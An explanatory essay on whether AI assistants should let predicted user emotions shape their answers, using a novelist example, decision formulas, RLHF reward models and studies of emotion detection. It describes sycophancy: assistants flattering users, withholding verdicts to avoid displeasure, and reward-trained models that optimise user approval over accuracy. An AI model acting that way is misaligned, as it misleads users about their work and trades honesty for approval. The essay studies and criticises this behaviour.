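# Should an AI assistant's decisions depend on how it predicts the user will feel?

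## What does it mean to act on a guess about a user's feelings?

AI assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini are built on language models trained on enormous amounts of human writing, and they can infer a good deal about a user's mood from how the user writes. So an assistant often has an estimate of whether the user is frustrated, sad or pleased, and of how they will react to a given answer. Sometimes that estimate is a good reason to answer differently, but sometimes the assistant changes its answer only to avoid displeasing the user, which leaves the user worse off.

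A user has spent four years on a novel. Late one night she pastes in the manuscript and asks whether it is ready to send to literary agents. She mentions that it has been a hard year and that the book got her through it. The opening works, but the plot becomes incoherent in the middle, so the manuscript isn't ready. The assistant guesses that she is fragile right now and that an honest answer will hurt her.

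Her fragile state is her *current emotion*, which exists before the assistant replies. The hurt is an *anticipated reaction*, which depends on what the assistant writes. *Predicted emotion* covers both. According to *Affective Context Amplifies Sycophancy in LLM Responses* (Li, Menon and colleagues, 2026), users may disclose an emotion directly, the surrounding conversation may signal it, or a system may have it stored in memory from earlier chats. *Affective context* means all such information that a model has when it answers. The novelist disclosed the hard year, but the assistant is inferring her fragility tonight from the hour and perhaps from an apologetic phrase or two. That inference could easily be wrong, since some people write at one in the morning because they work nights.

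Based on its estimate of her feelings, the assistant can change its *tone*, meaning the warmth, length and pace of the reply and the order of the points. It can change its *stance*, the judgment that the reply conveys about whether the book is ready. If she has also asked it to email the manuscript to thirty agents, it can change what it does. It can send the emails, ask her to wait, or (much worse) send only five without telling her. It can also refer her to an editor for the book, to a crisis line if her messages suggest that she is in danger, or to a safer system if the developer has built one for such conversations.

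Tone and stance can be hard to separate. An assistant could tell the writer that her book is "not ready" in the ninth paragraph, after eight paragraphs of praise, and she might reasonably think it was ready. A workable test is whether the gentle and blunt versions would leave a sensible reader with the same belief about the book. If they would, the assistant has changed only its tone.

### Where the ideas come from

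*Affective computing* is the field that builds systems to recognise, simulate or respond to human emotion. The engineer Rosalind Picard (1997), in *Affective Computing*, defined it as "computing that relates to, arises from, or deliberately influences emotions". Picard (2010) recalled that the idea used to seem ludicrous. She cited evidence that emotion can disturb rational thought but is also essential to perception and decision-making, and she argued that computers would need emotional skills to communicate naturally with people. In one of her examples, a colleague turns up very late for an important engagement. You may lash out at her if she looks carefree, but feel relief and ask what happened if she looks harried and apologetic. Your response changes because you learn something about the situation from her expression. Picard's definition also includes computing meant to *influence* emotion,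 which is a different activity with different risks.

In a 1955 essay reprinted in *Interaction Ritual* (1967), the sociologist Erving Goffman defined *face* as "the positive social value a person effectively claims for himself" by the way he presents himself in an encounter. The novelist presents herself as a writer with a finished book, and telling her it is "not ready" threatens that claim. Goffman observed that social groups expect their members to protect other people's face as well as their own. Members do this by leaving awkward facts unstated and wording replies with careful ambiguity, which can protect the other person's face without protecting their welfare. Still, he thought that keeping face was ordinarily "a condition of interaction, not its objective". People usually have another purpose, such as giving advice, and try to achieve it without humiliating anyone, whereas an assistant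 that sets out to keep the novelist happy makes protecting her face the purpose.

In AI research, *sycophancy* means agreeing with or flattering a user at the expense of accuracy or sound judgment. *ELEPHANT* (Cheng, Yu and colleagues, 2026) builds on Goffman and describes it as excessive preservation of the user's face, either by affirming the self-image the user wants (positive face) or by avoiding anything that would challenge it (negative face). The paper adds that the same behaviour can be right or wrong depending on context, because validation may comfort one person and mislead another. Li and colleagues use the term *evasive sycophancy* for replies that avoid disagreement by taking no stance at all. An example would be "Finishing a novel is a huge achievement, and only you can know when it's ready," which contains no false statement about the book but doesn't answer the writer's question.

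The other ancestor is *ingratiation*, which the social psychologist Edward Jones studied in the 1960s. *Observers' Perceptions of Ingratiation Strategies and Context* (Hamilton, 1983) quotes his definition: "a class of strategic behaviors illicitly designed to influence a particular other person" about how attractive one's personal qualities are. Jones's tactics included praising the other person, conforming to their opinions, and presenting oneself favourably. In Hamilton's account of the theory, the incentive to ingratiate grows with the reward on offer, shrinks with the penalty for being caught, and depends on how much power the other person has over both. Goffman illustrates this in a footnote with a cynical British civil servant, who held that feelings matter in proportion to the rank of the person who has them. On this view, nobody need consider a junior clerk's feelings if the public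 interest required the clerk's removal, but a Permanent Secretary's feelings would have to be considered.

In this theory, whether an act is ingratiation depends on its motive. Roos Vonk, in the encyclopedia entry *Ingratiation*, points out that helping a friend study for an exam is ingratiation if you do it because you want the friend's car, and otherwise is kindness. Ingratiators often don't realize what they are doing, and their targets enjoy the flattery and so have little reason to look closely at it. It is unclear whether a language model has motives in the sense Jones meant. Li and colleagues avoid this question by comparing a model's verdict on a stranger's conduct or opinion with its response when the same words come from the user. They find that models generally judge the user more softly, and that for most models the difference is larger when the model has information about the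 user's emotions.

### Evidence and target

A predicted emotion can enter a decision in two quite different ways, and a little notation helps to keep them apart. Let V(a) be the value to the user of a response *a*, and let E stand for the expected value, the average over the possibilities weighted by how likely each one is. An assistant that uses emotion as *evidence* picks the response with the highest

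E[V(a) | message, emotion]

where the bar means "given". The emotion counts only because it bears on which response will do the user most good.

Suppose the assistant could send the novelist a full list of forty problems or a short reply about the three worst. Both tell her that the book isn't ready. For a steady writer, the full list is worth 10 and the short reply 8, in arbitrary units. A fragile writer might give up writing after seeing all forty problems, so for her the full list is worth only 5, while the short reply is still worth 8. If *p* is the probability that she is fragile, the full list has an expected value of 10 − 5*p*, and the short reply is better if *p* is above 0.4. The assistant should therefore send the full list if *p* is 0.2, but a guess about her mood can be worth using even when it is well short of certain.

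An assistant that uses emotion as a *target* picks the response with the highest

E[V(a)] + λS(a)

where S(a) is the user's predicted reaction, with higher numbers for a more pleased user, and λ (lambda) is the weight on pleasing her. Now compare a candid review, with V = 10 and S = 3, against a flattering one, with V = 6 and S = 8. The totals are 10 + 3λ and 6 + 8λ. They are equal when 4 = 5λ, so flattery wins once λ exceeds 0.8. Nothing about the book or about her interests changes at that point. The threshold is simply the value lost divided by the extra pleasure gained, and it would be a different number if we measured pleasure on a different scale.

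The outcome also depends on what other replies are available. An added evasive reply with V = 7 and S = 7 beats both of the others whenever λ lies between 0.75 and 1. This is one simple way evasive sycophancy can arise, since a moderate weight on pleasing the user leads the assistant to withhold its verdict, while outright praise takes a heavier weight. If the added reply is instead a candid review in a kinder tone, with V = 10 and S = 6, flattery loses until λ passes 2, so the kinder tone protects the candid verdict only up to that weight.

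Researchers have already used weighted sums like this to model human politeness. *Polite Speech Emerges From Competing Social Goals* (Yoon, Tessler and colleagues, 2020) models a speaker whose friend has written a terrible poem and wants an opinion. One term rewards being informative, and it rises with the probability that the listener will work out the speaker's real opinion. (This is close to the test for tone and stance above.) Another term rewards making the listener feel good, and it rises with how good the listener will then think the poem is. This second term does not depend on the poem's actual quality, so "amazing" scores best however bad the poem is. *A practical introduction to the Rational Speech Act modeling framework* (2021) explains that such a term gives speakers an incentive to tell white lies. The 2020 model also has a third goal, coming across as both honest and kind, which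 favours indirect phrases like "not amazing". The version with all three goals predicted people's choices better than versions with fewer.

So most people seem to have a λ above zero. In *Cognitive models can reveal interpretable value trade-offs in language models*, Murthy, Zhao and colleagues (2025) fitted the same formula to language models' answers about cakes and presentations as well as poems, and estimated the weights that each model's choices imply. Researchers can therefore measure how far a model's choices lean towards pleasing the listener, although this doesn't show that the model contains such a formula.

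In practice, an assistant acquires any weight like λ mostly through training, rather than from someone setting its value directly. In *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF), people rate or compare a model's responses, and developers then adjust the model towards responses that people are likely to prefer. Since people can't rate every response, developers train a second model, the *reward model*, to predict human ratings or reactions, and use its score in place of human ratings. *The History and Risks of Reinforcement Learning and Human Feedback* (Lambert, Gilbert and Zick, 2023) describes this as a model of human preferences acting as the reward function. A high rating can reflect good advice or a pleasant feeling, and developers can't tell which from the score alone.

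Sometimes the score is almost entirely S(a). In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025), researchers trained a reward model on a million conversations with Meta's assistant, Meta AI, to predict when a user would respond with a "love" reaction. A tenth of the conversations had one. High-scoring replies were often emotionally rich and empathetic, and many were farewells ("Keep shining your light!"). The reward model was poor at telling factual replies from non-factual ones, and the researchers concluded that it was probably useful only for improving tone or style. That seems right, since a score like this would be of little use for judging whether a novel's plot holds together.

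*RLVER* (2025) went further and made predicted feeling the whole reward, in order to make models more empathetic. It had a model talk to a simulated user, whose emotion score moves between 0 and 100 after each reply, and trained the model on the final score divided by 100. S and V may be almost the same when someone wants comfort, but they differ for the novelist's question. If her reaction were all that counted, the flattering review would beat the candid one by 8 to 3.

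### When feelings are part of the user's interests

*The Incentives that Shape Behaviour* (Carey, Langlois and colleagues, 2020) gives a more formal version of the distinction between evidence and target. It draws a decision as a diagram with arrows from causes to effects, and asks which variables a decision-maker has an incentive to *respond to* and which to *control*. Its example is a lecturer who wants good test results and must decide whether to put a lecture online. The lecturer has an incentive to respond to the number of graduate students in the class, but can't change that number. The decision does affect attendance, which in turn affects the results, so the lecturer can have an incentive to control attendance. A control incentive can arise only where a path of arrows runs from the decision, through the variable, to whatever the decision-maker is trying to maximise.

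The novelist's current emotion, like the number of graduate students, is already there when the assistant chooses its reply. Her reaction comes afterwards, and once the formula includes S(a), the path runs through that reaction. One remedy is to remove the path. *Agent Incentives* (2021) describes a content recommendation system that may try to shift users' opinions to improve its score. With a redesigned objective, changing opinions no longer helps its score, but the system still has an incentive to deliver content that people want.

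Cutting every path through the user's feelings would go too far, however. A miserable night is bad for the novelist, and a good adviser would give that some weight, so her feelings belong in V. The assistant then has a legitimate reason to influence how she feels, and the diagram has a path through her reaction even if the assistant's only goal is to benefit her. A control incentive on her feelings therefore doesn't prove that anything has gone wrong.

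The problem with λS(a) in the worked example is that V should already include how the user feels. The flattering review's 6 includes a happy evening, and the candid review's 10 is what remains after subtracting a bad one. Adding λS(a) either counts the same evening twice or counts something other than her welfare, such as her approval of the assistant, a good rating, or a conversation without a complaint.

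This failure is called *anticipatory appeasement*. The assistant changes a stance or an action to avoid a predicted bad reaction, when nothing relevant to the user's interests calls for the change. Psychologists use similar terms more broadly. *Appeasement in human emotion, social practice, and personality* (1997) contrasts reactive appeasement, such as embarrassment after a social offence, with anticipatory forms such as polite modesty, which make conflict less likely. In people this is often harmless or useful. The definition for assistants excludes changes of tone, as long as the assistant's judgment is still clear to the user.

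Many changes that spare the novelist's feelings fall outside it. If she is writing from a hospital waiting room, the assistant can offer to go through the manuscript tomorrow. If a run of rejections would be dangerous for her this month, the assistant has reason to advise against sending the book out now, because her emotional state affects whether the plan is sound. But her emotional state can't justify telling her that the plot holds together, because it doesn't change whether the plot does.

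One objection is that anyone who wants to flatter can claim that the user's happiness is the relevant interest. Occasionally that will be true. If she plans to print a dozen copies for her family, the book's slow middle hardly matters, and she may get more from hearing what works. But then what she wants has changed V, so the assistant can reach the gentler answer without giving her reaction extra weight. In the original case she asked about literary agents, who will judge the book without knowing what kind of year she has had. If the assistant can't tell which case it is in, it can ask her what she wants to do with the book.

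## How well can an assistant tell what a user feels, or will feel?

In the novelist's example, the assistant should send the shorter list of problems if the chance that she is fragile is above 0.4. How well this rule works depends on how accurately the assistant estimates that chance. It can estimate her mood from what she writes, her tone of voice if she is speaking, and her face if the camera is on. Current systems do much better with words than with tone of voice or faces, but even with words they are often wrong about what a particular person feels. There is very little evidence on whether they can predict how someone will react to an answer before sending it.

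### What counts as a correct reading?

To detect emotion in text, older systems search for particular words or use *sentiment analysis*, which sorts sentences into positive and negative. Newer ones use a language model. For voice, software can measure features such as pitch, loudness and speed, although many voice assistants transcribe speech first and lose this information. For faces, researchers record which muscles move, and software increasingly does this for them. Each method produces a label such as "angry", and someone then has to decide whether the label is right.

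To label what a person felt, researchers can ask the person, ask outsiders to judge, or hire actors and use the emotion they were playing. These methods can give quite different results. A system that scores well against outsiders' labels reads people roughly as other people do, and other people may be wrong. Dawel, Krumhuber and Palermo (2025) argue in *Faking It Isn't Making It* that research on faces has confused how accurately people read the emotion behind an expression with how they respond to its outward appearance. People don't always know or admit what they feel, but self-reports are usually the closest thing to what an assistant needs to know.

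Outsiders often disagree with people's own reports of their emotions. In *Can Third-parties Read Our Emotions?* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2025), 123 American social media users submitted 729 of their own posts and marked which of 27 emotions, if any, each one expressed. Strangers and five language models then labelled the same posts. Averaged over the emotions, 38% of the models' labels matched the writer's, and the models found half of the emotions the writers had marked. The strangers' labels were about as likely to be right, but the strangers found only 24 to 29% of the marked emotions. The models did better than the strangers overall, but still did poorly. They date from 2024 or earlier (GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet were among them), and current models may do better, but even a better model can't detect a feeling that left no trace in the post.

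### Faces

*Emotional Expressions Reconsidered* (Barrett, Adolphs and colleagues, 2019) reviews the evidence on whether facial expressions reveal anger, disgust, fear, happiness, sadness and surprise. For a scowl to reveal anger, people must usually scowl when they are angry (*reliability*) and seldom scowl otherwise (*specificity*). The review cites a meta-analysis of 47 studies with 3,599 participants, in which the face commonly associated with the emotion appeared in about 19% of emotional events, with averages for single emotions ranging from 15% to 25%. A system that relied on these faces alone would therefore miss about four in five episodes. Specificity is mostly unknown, because few studies report how often the same face appears without the emotion.

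In one study the review cites, only 8 of 55 judo fighters who had just won a match produced the cheek-raising smile that people associate with real happiness, and all 8 did so while interacting with someone. People get closer to the textbook faces when a researcher asks them to pose an emotion, so software can seem more accurate on posed faces than it would be on real users. Its accuracy can also vary widely between emotions. *Emotional engagement and perceived empathy in live vs. automated psychological interviews* reports that one commercial program, AFFDEX, identified 91% of happy expressions but 35% of sad ones and 1% of fearful ones. That program would be better at detecting when the novelist is pleased than when she is upset.

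Other emotion researchers disagreed with the review. *Mapping the Passions* (2019), published in the same issue of the journal, argues that testing only six emotions can't establish what faces can show, because people express dozens of distinct emotions, often with the body and voice as well. *Sixteen facial expressions occur in similar contexts worldwide* (Cowen, Keltner and colleagues, 2021) applied machine learning to real-world behaviour and found that each kind of expression was associated with particular settings, such as weddings or sporting competitions. These associations were 70% preserved across 12 world regions. This is good evidence that expressions aren't arbitrary, but the study linked them to settings rather than feelings, and many people smile at weddings they aren't enjoying.

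Two later papers disagree about whether the link between emotions and their predicted facial expressions is strong enough to count as reliable. *Do Emotions Result in their Predicted Facial Expressions?* (Durán and Fernández-Dols, 2021) reports an average co-occurrence of 0.13 for complete expressions and 0.23 with partial ones included, and a correlation of 0.30 between the intensity of the emotion and that of the expression. Durán and Fernández-Dols concluded that emotions do not reliably co-occur with their predicted faces. *Emotions do reliably co-occur with predicted facial signals* (2023) draws the opposite conclusion from the same data, because the association is larger than 76% of the effects reported in meta-analyses in personality and social psychology.

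Both sides can be right about the numbers, because an effect that is large by the standards of social psychology can still be little help in judging one person. A correlation of 0.30 leaves 91% of the variation unexplained. An assistant has to judge one person, so for its purposes Barrett and colleagues are right that a face without context is weak evidence of emotion.

### Frustration in text

Companies have a reason to detect frustration, since frustrated customers often hang up and don't come back. In *Stupid robot, I want to speak to a human!*, Hernandez Caralt, Sekulić and colleagues (2024) studied a system that books appointments and routes callers to the right department. Three in-house experts marked whether the user was frustrated in each of 555 real conversations from one week. Their agreement was 0.48, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, so they often disagreed even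 with guidelines and the full transcript. About a third of the conversations were finally labeled "frustrated".

The researchers compared several alternatives with the company's existing detector, which looked for swear words, insults and words for negative emotions. The existing detector was never wrong when it flagged a conversation (100% precision), but it caught only 1% of the frustrated ones (1% recall).

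| Method | Flags that were right | Frustrated conversations caught |
|---|---|---|
| Keyword list | 100% | 1% |
| Sentiment model, last message only | 51% | 58% |
| Sentiment model, whole conversation | 34% | 92% |
| Emotion classifier trained on similar dialogues, last message only | 45% | 52% |
| Dialogue-breakdown features | 78% | 46% |
| GPT-4o, whole conversation | 74% | 96% |
| Llama 3.1 405B with two examples, whole conversation | 75% | 96% |

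The keyword list failed because people rarely swore at the system. The average user turn was about three words long, and users showed frustration by repeating a request or rejecting what the system offered. The dialogue-breakdown method did fairly well without modeling emotion because it measures things like repetition and length. GPT-4o got much better when given the whole conversation, but sentiment models got worse, partly because the system's own apologies ("I'm sorry") outweighed the user's words. All the methods tended to misclassify long, calm negotiations, in which the user turns down one time slot after another, as frustration.

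This work is from 2024, and language models have improved a lot since. It's hard to say how much better they are at this task, because newer studies use a harder test. *Beyond Fluent Responses* (Saito, Numaya and colleagues, 2026) used 107 ChatGPT conversations in which the users had marked the answers that dissatisfied them. The task was to pick out the user messages that followed such an answer, which made up 17.8% of the total. The score was a kind of average precision, on which random guessing gets 17.8. GPT-5.1 scored about 26 from the user's message alone, and the best methods reached about 33.

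GPT-5.1's lower score doesn't show that it is worse than GPT-4o, because the two results aren't comparable. GPT-5.1 had to detect dissatisfaction, which is broader than frustration, and it saw only one or two messages rather than a whole conversation. The source of the labels also matters. Experts who label a transcript can mark only the frustration that shows in it, so GPT-4o caught 96% of the visible frustration. Users can also report feelings they never expressed, and no detector could find all of those in the text.

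Some newer detectors rely less on emotional language. *TRACE* (2026) describes one in which a language model looks for several signs of dissatisfaction, each with a fixed weight. Correcting the AI has a weight of 1.0, repeating a request 0.8, and expressing frustration or disappointment only 0.5. The designers chose these weights, but the weights are consistent with the booking system, where repetition was a better clue than rude words.

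### Why most flags can be wrong

Whether a flag is likely to be right depends on how common frustration is in the first place. Suppose that 5% of messages come from frustrated users, and that a detector catches 70% of these and falsely flags 10% of the others. Out of 1,000 messages, 50 come from frustrated users, and the detector flags 35 of them. It also flags 95 of the other 950. So only 35 of its 130 flags are right, or about 27%. In general,

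share of flags that are right = *rc* / (*rc* + (1 − *r*)*f*)

where *r* is the share of messages from frustrated users, *c* is the share of those that the detector catches, and *f* is the share of the other messages that it falsely flags.

The GPT-4o detector's flags would also be less reliable if the company used it more widely. It falsely flagged 17% of the calm conversations, which was tolerable when a third of all users were frustrated, because the researchers had chosen parts of calls where people tend to get annoyed. If only 5% of users were frustrated and the error rates stayed the same, about 23% of its flags would be right instead of 74%. With two examples added to the prompt, GPT-4o falsely flagged only 3% of the calm conversations but caught only 66% of the frustrated users. At a 5% base rate, about 54% of that version's flags would be right.

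Nobody has a good figure for how often users get upset in ordinary chats with an assistant. *Human-AI Collaboration at Scale* (2026) found some friction in 49.7% of 250,000 conversations with Claude, but that figure includes any difficulty or misunderstanding, and most people can clear up a misunderstanding without getting upset.

A flag that is usually wrong can still be informative. In the example, it raises the probability of frustration from 5% to 27%. Suppose that fragile writers are equally rare and that a detector for fragility has the same error rates. After one flag, the probability that the novelist is fragile is 27%, which is still below the 40% threshold, so the assistant should send her the full list. A second flag would raise it to 72%, but only if the detector's mistakes on the two messages were independent. They usually aren't, because someone who always writes apologetically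 will set off the detector every time.

### Voice

Tone of voice should supply some of what a three-word message leaves out. *Voice-Native LLMs Hear Frustration but Do Not Listen to It* (Luo, Lu and Salam, 2026) tested eight models that take in sound directly, including two of Google's Gemini models. The researchers used synthetic speech to record four versions of each of 353 questions on general knowledge, science, maths and following instructions, combining neutral or frustrated wording with a neutral or frustrated voice. The same synthetic speaker read all four versions, so the researchers could separate the effect of the words from the effect of the voice.

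Most of the models could recognise strong anger. When actors spoke neutral sentences angrily, seven of the eight models labelled 73 to 100% of the clips "frustrated" rather than "neutral", with no false alarms on calm clips. The eighth, Muse Spark 1.3, labelled only 21% "frustrated". But the synthetic frustrated voice was milder, and with neutral wording no model labelled more than 3.1% of those clips frustrated. On 15-second excerpts, the models were right 48 to 50% of the time, no better than chance. Ten human listeners were right 65% of the time on the same excerpts, but still missed 44% of the frustrated voices and heard frustration in a quarter of the neutral ones.

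To find out where the information went, the researchers used *probes*, small classifiers trained on a model's internal activity, which can detect information that the model's output doesn't reflect. They could probe only Qwen2.5-Omni and MiMo-Audio, the two models whose internals are open. Given the neutral and frustrated readings of the same question, a probe on the middle of the component that processes sound picked the frustrated one 67% of the time for Qwen and 69% for MiMo, where chance is 50%. At the point where the model is about to answer, the figures were 61% for Qwen and 54% for MiMo, the latter indistinguishable from chance. MiMo seems to lose most of the signal early, when it compresses the sound into the form its language model takes as input. Qwen's drop is small, and the margin of error around its 61% extends up to 67%. Qwen's stated labels were still at chance, so it had information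 about the voice that it didn't use.

When the wording was frustrated but the voice was neutral, the models labelled 40 to 75% of the clips as frustrated, although their instructions were to ignore the words and judge only the tone. Three of the models were more likely to label a clip as frustrated when the voice was more agitated, but only if the words were frustrated too.

Luo and colleagues also checked whether the models still answered the questions correctly. A frustrated voice made no detectable difference to accuracy for seven of the eight models, and frustrated wording made little difference for any of them. The wording result supports the conclusion that these models stay steady when a user is annoyed, because they detected the frustration and answered about as well. The voice result doesn't, because the models may not have detected the frustration at all. If developers train a later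 version to pick up on tone, its answers might still change. The remaining model, MiMo-V2.6-Flash, answered 7.7 percentage points more accurately when the voice was frustrated but almost never labelled it as frustrated, so a voice can apparently affect a model's answers without affecting what the model reports about the voice.

The recordings limit how far these results generalise. They were synthetic, in English, and each contained a single question with a definite answer. The frustration was also faint enough that a separate emotion recogniser classified 82% of the frustrated clips as neutral. Frustration may be easier to detect in real users who have had to repeat themselves several times.

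### Emotion inside text models

Probes on text models also find emotional information that the models don't report, at least in small models. Zhang and Zhong (2025), in *Decoding Emotion in the Deep*, tested Qwen3 models on Reddit-style posts labelled with one of six emotions or "neutral". When asked directly, the smallest model gave the correct label 51% of the time, while a probe on its internal activity got 72%. For the much larger Qwen3-8B, the figures were 79% and 81%, so it could report nearly everything the probe could find. However, another Qwen model had supplied the labels and had rewritten or invented many of the posts. The scores therefore measure agreement with a related model about what a post expresses, and nobody asked the people who wrote the posts what they felt.

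Choi and Weber (2026), in *Latent Structure of Affective Representations in Large Language Models*, used Reddit comments with human labels and gave models a long list of emotions to choose from. Gemma-2-9B chose correctly about 19% of the time and Mistral-7B about 14%. Yet simple classifiers could tell any two emotions apart from Gemma's internal activity with over 90% accuracy on average. Some of that gap comes from the set-up, since choosing between two emotions is much easier than choosing from a long list, and the researchers trained the classifiers only on comments that the model had already labelled correctly. Their most practical result is that the arrangement of emotions inside a model helps to estimate how uncertain its label is. An assistant needs this kind of estimate if it is going to compare a probability with a threshold. (Researchers can also use such internal patterns to steer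 a model's behaviour.)

Researchers also give language models emotional-intelligence tests, which ask what a person in a described situation feels or how to handle it. A good score shows that a model knows a lot about emotions in general, but it is limited evidence that the model can tell what a particular user feels. The test question includes the relevant facts about an imaginary person, and the accepted answer is typically the one that experts or most people would give. The novelist has made only one remark about a hard year, and the assistant needs to work out how she feels, even if most people in her position would feel something else.

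### Forecasting a reaction

An assistant can look for signs of a user's current emotion in what they have already written or said, but it has to predict how they will react to an answer they haven't seen. People often get such predictions wrong too. Predicting reactions is also harder to learn from experience. If the assistant softens its verdict and the novelist is pleased, her reaction doesn't show whether she would have taken the plain verdict well.

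Some developers train models to predict how users will feel. In *EmoLLM* (2026), a model infers the user's needs and emotional state, predicts how a candidate reply is likely to affect the user, and then keeps or revises the reply. It writes out these predictions only during training. This training may well improve the replies, but better replies wouldn't show that the predictions match what real users feel.

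Saito and colleagues came closest to checking this directly in one part of their study. They gave models only ChatGPT's answer, without the user's next message, and tested whether the models could tell if the user had marked that answer as dissatisfying. GPT-5.1 scored 20.3, or 18.9 when the prompt included two examples, against 17.8 for guessing. Two small models that the researchers trained on the task scored 32.0 and 31.1, about as well as they did from the user's reply. So the answers seem to contain clues about how users will react, but a model may need specific training to find them. The evidence is thin because there were only 824 messages, the small models' scores varied by six or seven points depending on how the researchers split the data, and messages from one conversation could end up in both the training set and the test set.

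The test was also unfair in that the models didn't see the user's question. A real assistant has the question and the rest of the conversation, which should help, but more context doesn't always improve the result. GPT-5.1 was worse at detecting dissatisfaction from the answer and the user's reply together (about 20) than from the reply alone (about 26). One likely reason is that it mistook ordinary changes of subject for displeasure.

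For now, an assistant should be less confident that an honest answer will upset someone than that they are already upset. Both judgments are uncertain, and predicting the reaction usually also depends on judging the person's current mood.

### Who gets misread

In the study of social media posts, strangers identified a writer's emotions better if they shared the writer's age group, gender and race than if they differed on at least two of these. Giving the language models the writer's demographic details helped only slightly. All the writers lived in the United States, and Li, Zhou and colleagues couldn't recruit enough Hispanic or non-binary participants to include those groups, so the study can't show how well models identify their emotions.

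Cultural differences are better documented for faces. Barrett and colleagues describe how friends in the United States and Europe greet each other with a quick raise of the eyebrows, a greeting that is impolite between adults in Japan. Westerners associate a wide-eyed, gasping face with fear, but people in the Trobriand Islands of Papua New Guinea read it as anger or a threat. Barrett and colleagues found no studies that measured how people in small, remote societies spontaneously move their faces during emotional events.

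There is much less evidence on dialects and neurodivergent users, such as autistic people. But a detector that treats short, blunt sentences as a sign of irritation will keep misjudging someone who always writes that way, whether because they are autistic, are using a second language, or just don't like typing. Its overall accuracy can still be high, even if the same few people receive a large share of the false flags.

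Comparing a user's message with their earlier ones might help. One of Saito and colleagues' methods looked for unusual messages, and its score rose from 20.0 to 32.8 when it had the user's previous message as well as the current one. The previous message was particularly useful when the current one was short. In one case, a user asked, entirely in capitals, for an Instagram bio for a shop, and answered the result with the single word "SHORTER". The capitals meant little because the user had already been using them, but the sudden brevity was a clue. Not every method improved, and the researchers didn't test whether the comparison reduces errors for any particular group. It also requires some history with the user, so if tonight is the novelist's first conversation with the assistant, there is nothing to compare her message with.

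## When does responding to a user's emotion help the user?

An early experiment on this question avoided the problem of misreading people by asking them how they felt. Klein, Moon and Picard (1999), in *This Computer Responds to User Frustration*, told 70 people that they had a chance to win $100 for testing a new web-based adventure game. For half of them, the character kept freezing while the timer ran on. After five minutes the computer stopped the game and showed each player one of three questionnaires. One asked closed questions that left no room to mention feelings or the delays. Another let players vent about the problem and how it had made them feel. The third asked mostly the same questions as the second, but also responded to the answers. A player who reported a lot of frustration might read "Wow, it sounds like you felt really frustrated playing this game." The computer then asked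 if that was about right, expressed sympathy, and apologised for its part in the bad experience.

Everyone then played the game again, this time without delays. They had to play for three minutes and could continue for up to twenty, but the researchers had deliberately made the game boring and offered no reward for staying. Players who had received sympathy stayed longer than the others. Going by the published test statistics, they outlasted players whose feelings the computer ignored by about 0.8 standard deviations, and players who only vented by about 1.2. Those are large effects, but each group had only 23 or 24 people, so the true effects could be much smaller. Players who only vented stayed no longer than those who were ignored, so giving people a place to complain apparently wasn't enough.

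Klein and colleagues concluded that the sympathetic messages had relieved the players' frustration. That is plausible, but the messages also lengthened play for people whose first game had run smoothly, and the experiment found no significant difference between the two effects. If the messages worked only by relieving frustration, they should have done more for the people who had been frustrated. Some players may just have liked a computer that was nice to them. (With so few people, the experiment could easily have missed a real difference.)

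It is also unclear whether the extra playing time was good for the players, since the game was dull and they gained nothing by staying. In the novelist's example, playing time is closer to S, how pleased the user is, than to V, what the response is worth to her. A company could use the same messages to keep people using a bad product, and Klein and colleagues discussed possible misuse in a longer account of the experiment.

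Sympathy can also make people report more frustration. In a small experiment with 30 students, an error message interrupted an online survey, and an on-screen character then apologised, sympathised or said nothing. Students who got an apology or sympathy reported more frustration than those who got neither, but they blamed the program rather than themselves. The program was at fault, so the character's response may have helped them even though they felt worse.

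### Tutors that respond to frustration and confusion

Teaching offers a better test, because researchers can measure what the student learned as well as how the student felt. The program AutoTutor teaches through conversation, answering students' questions and correcting their misconceptions. A later version, Affective AutoTutor, also responds to boredom, confusion and frustration. According to the University of Notre Dame, it looks for signs of these in the student's face, body language and side of the conversation, then adapts its wording and the voice and expressions of an animated teacher.

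*A Time for Emoting* (D'Mello, Lehman and colleagues, 2010) compared two versions of a computer tutor, one that responded to students' emotions and one that ignored them. The version that responded to emotions improved learning for students who knew little about the subject, especially their deeper understanding of it. The paper did not report the same benefit for students who already knew more. One possible reason is that beginners who get stuck may decide the subject is beyond them and stop trying, and encouragement can keep them going. Students who know the subject are more likely to be stuck on a particular step, so a hint would be more useful to them.

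A tutor that recognises frustration can still respond to it badly. Education Week (2009) quoted an expert on these systems who had tried a blunter reply, in which the tutor told frustrated students that it had thought they could handle the problem and would have to rethink that. The designers hoped that more sophisticated students, perhaps those at college, would find this engaging, but it hadn't worked in experiments by then. The reply treated frustration as evidence of low ability, when the problem may just have been hard.

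Confusion is different from frustration, because a tutor should sometimes leave it alone. Suppose a student believes that heavy objects fall faster than light ones, and the tutor asks what would happen if someone tied a heavy stone to a light one. If she is right, the light stone should slow the heavy one down, but the pair should also fall faster than the heavy stone alone, because it weighs more. She is now confused because she has noticed that her belief contradicts itself. If the tutor explains the answer straight away, she will probably feel better, but she will lose the chance to work out what was wrong with the belief. She may also lose some enjoyment. *I Feel Your Pain*, a review of such tutors by D'Mello, Blanchard and colleagues, notes that finally mastering a challenging problem can trigger delight or pride.

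The tutor therefore has to judge whether the confusion is helping the student learn. If the student is trying new ideas, the tutor can wait or ask a question that narrows the problem. If she has given the same wrong answer three times, or her answers are getting shorter, she probably needs help. She may look the same in both cases, so the tutor learns more from her recent answers than from her face. A tutor that tried only to minimise confusion would step in even when the student is trying new ideas.

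These experiments predate tutors built on large language models, which can write a new explanation for each student and so may respond better to signs of confusion. These tutors can also produce a complete solution in seconds, which makes it easier to help a student too early.

### Frustration as evidence that the answer failed

Users of an AI assistant are often frustrated with the assistant itself. In that case their frustration is evidence about its last answer, and the assistant can estimate how strong this evidence is with the same formula that gave the share of a detector's flags that are right. Suppose that 20% of answers fail, and that users get visibly annoyed after 40% of the failures but only 5% of the good answers. The probability that an answer failed, given that the user is annoyed, is

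(0.2 × 0.4) / (0.2 × 0.4 + 0.8 × 0.05) = 0.08 / 0.12 ≈ 67%

The assistant should then reread the request and check its answer, because the chance of failure has more than tripled.

How strongly annoyance suggests a mistake depends heavily on how often good answers annoy people. An honest verdict on a novel may upset the writer almost as often when it is right as when it is wrong. If those rates are 40% and 50%, her annoyance raises the probability of a mistake only from 20% to about 24%. The assistant could still look at the manuscript again, particularly if she points to something it missed, but her annoyance is very weak evidence that the verdict was wrong. Annoyance is much stronger evidence of a mistake after a request like "make it under 200 words", because hardly anyone minds an answer that does what they asked.

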